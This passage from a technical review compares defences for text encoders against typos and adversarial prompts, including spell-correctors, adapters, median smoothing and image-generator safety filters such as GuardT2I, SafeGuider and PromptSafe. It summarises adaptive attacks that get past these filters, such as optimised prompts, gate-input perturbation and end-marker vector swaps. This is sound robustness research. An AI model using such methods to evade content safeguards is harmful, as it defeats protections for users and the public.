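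In a test with up to ten altered words per text, FiRo returned 91% of the original words on average, compared with 68% for Robust Encodings. When the attacker chose misspellings by testing them on BERT alone, FiRo was more accurate than Robust Encodings on the GLUE tasks. When the attacker tested them on the corrector and BERT together, FiRo was more accurate with up to five altered words and less accurate with more. BERT had been fine-tuned on ordinary text, so the setup resembles adding a corrector to a frozen encoder.

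Typos made by people were harder to correct. On about 53,000 typos from public code repositories, half of FiRo's corrections were right, and it fixed 46% of the errors. An older spell-corrector scored about 30% on both measures. FiRo had trained on artificial noise, and its candidate lists can't include words two edits away.

### Spell-checkers in search, and language models

In *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023) report that search retrievers fine-tuned to handle typos did worse on misspelt queries than ordinary retrievers behind a good separate spell-checker.

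The ToRoDer method moves the typo training to an earlier stage. An encoder reads misspelt text with some tokens hidden and compresses it. A second network then uses the compressed version to fill in gaps in the original text, including every word that was misspelt, so the encoder has to preserve what those words meant. ToRoDer considerably narrowed the gap to the spell-checker pipelines without harming performance on correctly spelled queries.

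These retrievers did worse than a spell-checker at first, even though training could change all their weights. Anyone who proposes a query adapter should therefore compare it with a spell-checker as well as with an undefended encoder. The choice of corrector matters a great deal, though, as the commercial spell-checker in Sun and Jiang's tests shows.

A large language model can correct much more than spelling. Rewriting claims with GPT-4o worked well in Magomere and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, but GPT-4o had also written the edited claims, which may have made the edits easier for it to undo. A language model writes its correction token by token, which takes longer than a single pass through a small adapter. The delay matters more for a search box than for an image generator that already takes several seconds.

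### Reading the embedding back as text

Filters for image generators guard against redirection but don't restore the original prompt. Some work on the embedding because disguised prompts look harmless or meaningless as text. In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct a prompt from the frozen encoder's embedding. They used 10 million ordinary web captions, some of them explicit, and no adversarial prompts.

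GuardT2I's reconstruction of a harmless caption is close to the original, but its reconstruction of a nonsense string that an attacker has optimised to produce nudity is often an explicit sentence. GuardT2I refuses a prompt if the reconstruction contains one of 25 listed words or differs too much from what the user typed. In tests, the check took 0.06 seconds and ran while the picture was being made, which took 17.8 seconds.

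Lowering the threshold for "too much" catches more unsafe prompts but also refuses more harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts in each of six collections, GuardT2I refused an average of 19% of harmless prompts, with a range from 0.35% to 42%. At that average rate, if 100 out of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, GuardT2I would catch 95 of them and refuse about 1,900 harmless ones. With the threshold set to refuse at most 5% of harmless prompts, about 12% of the attacks succeeded.

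Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, got much worse results when they tested GuardT2I themselves. GuardT2I let through only 27% of one set of harmless captions and 52% of another. A different threshold may explain part of the difference.

SafeGuider is simpler. Its three-layer network computes a safety score from the vector at the end marker. It wrongly flagged 0.70% and 0.15% of the same two sets of captions, and missed between 0.01% and 5.5% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the collection. These figures are far better, but the network may partly have learned to recognise captions, because the harmless examples were all picture captions, while the unsafe ones came from online art communities and attack programs.

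When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to delete instead of refusing the prompt. It keeps the six best combinations at each step and stops when the safety score is above 0.8 and the cosine similarity to the original embedding is at least 0.5. The generator then makes an image from the remaining words. This removed 82 to 93% of the detected nudity and added about 12 seconds to a generation time of 65 seconds.

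Both teams also attacked their own filters with full knowledge of how they work. At most 16% of attempts succeeded against GuardT2I (24% with a longer search) and at most 1.8% against SafeGuider. In both cases, the more often prompts got past the filter, the less often they tended to produce unsafe pictures. The two tests used different prompts and different detectors of unsafe pictures, so their results can't be used to rank the filters. Fixed collections of attacks are a weaker test. *DSS* (2026) reports that they caused fewer failures than prompts generated separately for each defence.

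Neither team tested harmless prompts with typos, which is the case that matters for restoration. A filter that refuses "a phpto of a dog" has a recovery fraction of zero at best, and the fraction is negative if the generator would have drawn the dog anyway. GuardT2I seems likely to make this mistake when a typo moves the embedding far enough to spoil the reconstruction. Yang and colleagues show it refusing a harmless prompt because the reconstruction garbled two rare words. SafeGuider might instead delete the misspelt word, which is no better if that word names the subject of the image.

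### The median of several noisy copies

Randomising relies on a different property of attacks. A search often finds a narrow spot where the model fails, and a little noise may be enough to leave it. Suppose that one number in an embedding should be 1. The attacked prompt gives 6, but five noisy copies of it give

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 6.0

The mean is 2.0 and the median is 1.0. If a stronger edit changes the last value to 60, the mean rises to 12.8 and the median stays at 1.0. An attack has to affect at least three of the five copies to move the median far.

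*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing for object detectors, because averaging gave no useful guarantee there. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the input by at most d, the new median lies between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) percentiles of the original noisy outputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the outputs in that range are all similar, the attacker can't change the result much.

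This is harder to use on text. Gaussian noise can't be added to letters, so it has to be added to the token vectors. A typo replaces some of those vectors with entirely different ones, and d can then be many times larger than any σ that leaves the prompt readable.

Combining whole embeddings is also awkward, because the usual method takes the median of each coordinate separately, and the result may resemble none of the copies. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the median (0, 0, 0).

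*Adaptive Median Smoothing* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to image generators already retrained to forget a concept such as nudity. Attackers can often bring the concept back with an optimised prompt. Equal noise on every token would distort harmless words too, so the method sets each token's noise according to its relevance to the forbidden concept. The researchers report that this protected better than the defences they compared it with, and that harmless prompts still gave good pictures.

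Smoothing at the text-encoding stage keeps inference time down. Repeating the whole generation for ten noisy copies would take about three minutes at the speed Yang and colleagues measured. Repeating only the text encoding takes a small fraction of that, because a generator runs its text encoder once per picture and its much larger image network dozens of times.

*Adaptive Median Smoothing* is poorly suited to restoring misspelt prompts because it looks for tokens related to a forbidden concept, not damaged ones. Smoothing in general is also a poor fit for ordinary typos. Nobody searched for a typo that would fool the encoder, so it probably doesn't sit in a narrow region of inputs that the encoder misreads. If the encoder misreads "phpto", it will also misread most slightly noisy versions of it, and the five numbers might be 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. Their median is no closer to 1 than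 the undefended value was.

### Which defence for which prompts

For ordinary typos, correction is the best first choice. It returns readable text that any encoder can use, the operator can inspect its mistakes, and in search it has beaten encoders trained on typos. An adapter could follow the corrector and repair what it missed. But a wrong correction erases the original spelling. Once a spell-checker has written "sack", the adapter receives the embedding of a valid word, with no sign of an error. A corrector that changes only words it can fix with high confidence, and leaves the rest to the adapter, would probably work better. Nguyen and Chen tested a similar combination by fine-tuning BERT on FiRo's output, and it did only slightly better than BERT fine-tuned on ordinary text.

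Against character edits found by search, Robust Encodings is the better choice for a classifier that the operator can retrain and that faces many attacks, because it offers a guarantee that no adapter here can match. FiRo is more suitable if the encoder must stay frozen and the meaning of the clean text matters, though it gives no guarantee. LEAF's results aren't comparable with either, because its attack changed one character per text rather than one per word.

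Correction does little against word substitutions. "Manchester Nations" contains no misspelling, and Sun and Jiang's method would keep "Nations" whenever BERT lists it as a candidate. Jones and colleagues say that their codes could also group synonyms, but they tested only misspellings. The case for a module that works on the encoder's output is strongest against word substitutions, and the only good test of combining such a module with another defence also used them. In DiffuseDef's experiments on news stories, averaging noisy copies helped far more with the trained denoising layer than without it. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) gives some support from object detection, where it reports that putting a denoising network in front of the detector made median smoothing more accurate.

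Disguised unsafe requests call for a filter, or for a module such as Embedding Sanitizer that removes the unsafe content. An operator who also wants to restore misspelt prompts should put the filter after the adapter, so that it checks the embedding the generator will use. SafeGuider's small network would then need retraining on the adapter's outputs. GuardT2I might refuse fewer harmless prompts, because it should turn the repaired embedding of "a phpto of a dog" back into "a photo of a dog", which is close to what the user typed. The operator could also switch the adapter on only when the prompt and its reconstruction match poorly, which would protect clean prompts from needless changes. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tried their filter with a restoration adapter.

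## Does the recovery survive an attacker who knows about the adapter?

Several of the recovery figures so far come from random edits, or from edits that an attacker found without the adapter in place. These figures can be too high, because an attacker who knows about the adapter can search again with it attached. This takes little extra effort, since the attacker can treat the encoder f and the adapter g as a single encoder, g(f(S)), and run the same search on it.

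### Searching again with the adapter in place

Suppose a classifier misreads a prompt whenever the prompt's embedding moves by more than 0.4. The attacker has two possible edits, A and B, that move the embedding in different directions. Without an adapter, A moves it farther, so an attacker searching for the largest displacement chooses A. The defender then trains an adapter on many edits like A, and the adapter learns to remove 90% of any movement in that direction.

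| | Displacement, bare encoder | Displacement, with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Edit B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the defender tests only edit A, the adapter appears to work very well. But an attacker who searches again will pick edit B, and the classifier will fail as it did before.

Suppose the classifier gets 80 of 100 prompts right when they are clean and 40 right under attack. If the adapter repairs all 40 lost prompts when researchers reuse the old edits, its recovery fraction is 1. But if an edit like B exists for 30 of those prompts, a new search lowers the score from 80 to 50, and the fraction is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. The score on reused edits is an upper limit on the score under a complete new search, because the old edits are still among the attacker's options.

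*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one someone builds after the defence is final, using everything they know about it. The attack is limited only by the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can see and change. The paper argues that anyone who proposes a defence should also attempt such an attack.

Surviving a weak adaptive attack is little evidence of robustness, though. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 of the published defences they examined, mostly for image classifiers. Almost all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the tests often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. The new attacks were simpler than the original ones, and in most cases they reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. Tramèr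 and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, not that the ideas underlying the defences are worthless.

Much of their advice applies to adapters. The attack should target the whole defence, so an operator who uses a spell-checker, an adapter and a filter has to test them together. If part of the defence is random, as in DiffuseDef, the attacker can average over many random draws.

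The attack must also maximise something that reflects real damage. Embedding distance is a doubtful choice because it barely correlated with damage in the experiments on video generators. A distance-based attack might fail against an adapter that a better-aimed attack would beat. The attack could instead imitate the internal features of a different, genuine input. For a text adapter, this would mean pushing the repaired embedding of "a photo of a lion" towards that of "a photo of a loon".

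### Few adaptive attacks on text defences

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys 50 papers on attacks and defences, most of which involve diffusion, the gradual removal of noise that many image generators use. Four of the papers describe defences: DiffuseDef, two methods that hide words of the input and have a language model fill the gaps, and CoDefend, which protects models that read both pictures and text. When the survey's search ended in May 2026, nobody had published an adaptive diffusion-based attack that broke any of the four.

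Attacks that take the defence into account exist for images. A defence called DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it before classification. The survey describes an attack that computes gradients through the whole denoising process, one segment at a time to save memory. It lowered the defended classifiers' accuracy under attack by 20% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and by 10% on ImageNet.

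The lack of a similar attack on text may mean that these defences are hard to break or that nobody has seriously tried, and a survey of published papers can't show which. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the defences unaudited, meaning that no attacker has computed gradients through the denoising steps as in the image attack. Li and colleagues did test DiffuseDef against two attacks that had access to the model's weights, and it resisted them only partly. They acknowledge that somebody might devise a new attack specifically for it.

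The survey also leaves out most adapters. CDAE doesn't use diffusion, and of the three text defences only DiffuseDef corrects an encoder's output. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that they may have missed attacks published only at security conferences.

### PromptSafe and its gate

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked the internals of their own defence, *PromptSafe*. PromptSafe is a redirection method for image generators, so its results concern unsafe pictures and don't include a recovery fraction.

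The researchers started with unsafe prompts in four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a safe prompt with a similar meaning. They kept 572 pairs in which CLIP rated the two prompts as similar and the picture generated from the rewrite passed a safety check.

For each category they then trained a soft prompt, which is a vector that goes in front of the prompt's own vectors. The training compares the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts while it makes a picture. Let n(P) be the prediction for prompt P, and n(v, P) the prediction with the soft prompt v added. For an unsafe prompt U and its safe rewrite R, the main loss is

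max(0, ‖n(v, U) − n(R)‖² − ‖n(v, U) − n(U)‖² + M)

This term reaches zero once the defended prediction is closer to the safe rewrite's than to the unsafe prompt's by a margin M. A second term, ‖n(v, R) − n(R)‖², penalizes changes the soft prompt makes to the predictions for safe prompts. Raising the weight on the main loss from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share of unsafe pictures in the sexual category from 6% to 1%, but also lowered caption match from 24.2 to 20.3.

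A small gate network reduces the harm done to ordinary prompts. It uses the prompt's CLIP embedding to estimate the prompt's toxicity as a number γ between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the soft prompt v by γ, so v is scaled close to zero when the prompt seems harmless. Without the gate, caption match was 22.6 instead of 26.3.

The next table gives the ordinary results. CogMorph and RT-Attack are tools that write prompts to get around safeguards.

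| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures, four trained categories | 38.2% | 2.4% |
| Unsafe pictures, five other categories | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| Unsafe pictures, MMA-Diffusion prompts | 88.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe pictures, CogMorph prompts | 13.8% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe pictures, RT-Attack prompts | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Caption match, harmless prompts | 26.6 | 26.3 |

PromptSafe added no measurable time per picture. In the same comparison, SafeGuider left 8.3% of pictures unsafe in the four trained categories.

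The adaptive tests assume an attacker who can change numbers inside the system. One attack disturbed the noise predictions during the training of the soft prompt. The other slightly changed the pooled text embedding that the gate reads, to make the gate misjudge the prompt.

| Attack | Unsafe pictures | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 26.10 |
| On the soft prompt's training | 9.13% | 26.16 |
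| On the gate's input | 11.00% | 24.59 |

The attack on the gate raised the share of unsafe pictures by about three quarters, from 6.25% to 11%. The 2.4% unattacked rate comes from the main experiment, so it is the wrong baseline for the 11%.

The attack degraded the gate more than the pictures. The gate recognised 69.6% of malicious prompts under attack, down from 99.1%. Its average toxicity score for these prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.59, which still leaves the soft prompts at more than half strength. If the undefended generator would have made unsafe pictures from about 38% of these prompts, as in the main test, the defence still prevented roughly 70% of those unsafe pictures under attack, down from 84%. The score for harmless prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.34, which probably explains the lower caption match, but a user who wants a harmless picture has no reason to raise that score.

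Jing and colleagues attacked the two parts separately. One attack tampered with the training, which requires access to the operator's systems that few attackers have. The other targeted only the gate's rating, whereas a real attacker needs a prompt that the gate rates as harmless and that still produces the forbidden picture.

### Attacks that nobody can type

Qi and colleagues found these two aims hard to combine when they attacked SafeGuider with typed prompts. They could get past the filter more directly by replacing a malicious prompt's end-marker vector with a harmless prompt's, but they argue that no user could do this by typing. They are right about CLIP, because it computes the end-marker vector from all the words before it.

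The attack on PromptSafe's gate has a similar problem. It changes the pooled embedding directly, so the attacker doesn't have to make the prompt less harmful. With typed text, any change that weakens the gate's response also changes the generator's input. The 11% could therefore overstate the risk to a service that accepts only text.

It could also understate it. Tests on embeddings usually allow only changes up to a certain size, and a typed edit can go well beyond that. In the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, one changed character reduced the cosine similarity of Stable Diffusion 1.5's text embedding to 0.56. If the embedding's length stays the same, it has moved by

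√(2 − 2 × 0.56) ≈ 0.94

times that length. A test that allows changes of up to half the length would never include this typo. Surviving an embedding attack guarantees safety against typed edits only if every permitted edit stays within the limit and the search finds the worst point inside it. Researchers can seldom show either.

Attacks on embeddings can still reveal the weakest part of a defence, as they did with PromptSafe's gate. They are also realistic against a service that accepts ready-made embeddings. Someone running an open generator at home could alter its embeddings too, but deleting the defence would be easier.

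To measure the risk from ordinary users, researchers need typed attacks on the complete system. PromptSafe did well against CogMorph and RT-Attack, but the prompts from those attacks rarely produced unsafe pictures even without a defence. Jing and colleagues report no typed attack that searched against the gate and the soft prompts together.

### What a convincing test would include

A test of a restoration adapter should meet these conditions:

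- The attacker edits text, knows the whole defended system and tries to make the final task fail.
- Some attack types and edit distances are absent from the adapter's training.
- The researchers train the adapter several times with different random seeds and attack each version afresh.
- They report task performance beside embedding similarity.
- They measure the clean cost on the same task.

Evaluators should also run several attacks and count a prompt as correct only if the system withstands all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given input. In DiffuseDef's results on news stories, each of the three main attacks fooled the classifier on 9 to 10% of the stories, on top of the 5% it got wrong without an attack. The combined accuracy would be about 84% if all three attacks fooled it on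 the same stories, and about 65% if they fooled it on entirely different ones. Evaluators should measure the undefended score the same way before calculating a recovery fraction.

Raising the allowed edit distance tests the attacker's search. With enough edits, an attacker can replace the entire prompt, so accuracy should eventually collapse. If it levels off instead, the search is probably missing harmful edits. If the defender changes the adapter after seeing the results, the attacker has to start the adaptive attack again.

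The table compares the main studies of small modules with these conditions. The last row is LEAF, which retrains the encoder, for comparison.

| Study | Attack on the whole defended system | Attacks absent from training | Measures | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari and colleagues, CDAE | No, random edits | Other strengths, same types | Similarity and finding the original sentence | Not measured on a task |
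| Li and colleagues, DiffuseDef | Yes, with existing attacks | Yes | Accuracy and distance | At most 0.2 points on the FreeLB++ encoder, up to 1 point on another hardened encoder |
| Nguyen and Le, Adapters Mixup | No, texts attacked in advance | Yes | Accuracy | 0.1 to 0.8 points |
| Jing and colleagues, PromptSafe | Separate attacks on two parts | Yes | Unsafe pictures and caption match | 0.3 points of caption match |
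| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, LEAF | Yes | Yes, more characters changed | Task scores and similarity | About 1 point on news stories |

Of the modules, DiffuseDef comes closest to answering this question. Li and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, but they attacked only 1,000 texts per dataset, which leaves a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The main gap is that they didn't test an attack designed to get around the denoising and the randomness.

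Heydari and colleagues retrained CDAE with six seeds, and its search accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The result is therefore repeatable, but all six versions faced random edits, so it doesn't show that the module would be hard for an attacker to beat.

The clearest evidence that task scores are needed comes from Li and colleagues' experiments on degraded pictures. Adapters trained only to bring the vectors closer to the clean ones did so, but made the answers worse.

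A plain restoration adapter would be easier to test than most of these systems because it has no randomness and the LEAF and Charmer searches need only the output of g(f(S)). Researchers could reuse LEAF's experiments almost unchanged.

### Typos and attackers without the weights

This standard is arguably too strict for protecting a search box from misspellings, because people who mistype a query aren't looking for the adapter's weak spot. Heydari and colleagues make a similar distinction and say that natural variation in language is the main problem in many practical settings. For misspellings, random edits are the right test if they resemble the mistakes people make. CDAE's training edits don't resemble those mistakes, since they change 70% of the content words.

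Even hostile users often know less than an adaptive test assumes. Qiu and colleagues designed Embedding Sanitizer for a closed commercial service and assumed an attacker who prepares prompts on an open image generator, then submits variants to the service. Testing with prompt edits found on the encoder without its adapter reasonably models that attacker's first attempt, especially if the service uses a public encoder such as CLIP. The attacker can then learn from the service's responses, so the attack gradually becomes adaptive without access to the weights.

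A defence can slow this learning. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler needed 3,174 queries on average against DiffuseDef and 784 against the adversarially trained encoder alone. An operator could make such an attack impractical for many people by limiting repeated, nearly identical requests.

A partial defence can also be worthwhile if it barely lowers accuracy on clean text. On news stories, DiffuseDef's layer raised the FreeLB++ encoder's accuracy under TextFooler by 29.8 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.2 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than one story in 150 is attacked. If a better attack cut the gain to 3 points, the layer would still help when more than one story in 16 was attacked, though the operator would have to decide whether that justifies nearly six times the computation.

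This argument is weaker for safety filters than for spelling. Once one person finds a prompt that gets through and posts it online, others can use it without doing their own search. Keeping the adapter's weights secret may not help for long either. If a service returns its repaired embeddings and uses a public encoder, an attacker can compute the unrepaired embeddings and train a copy of the adapter on the pairs.
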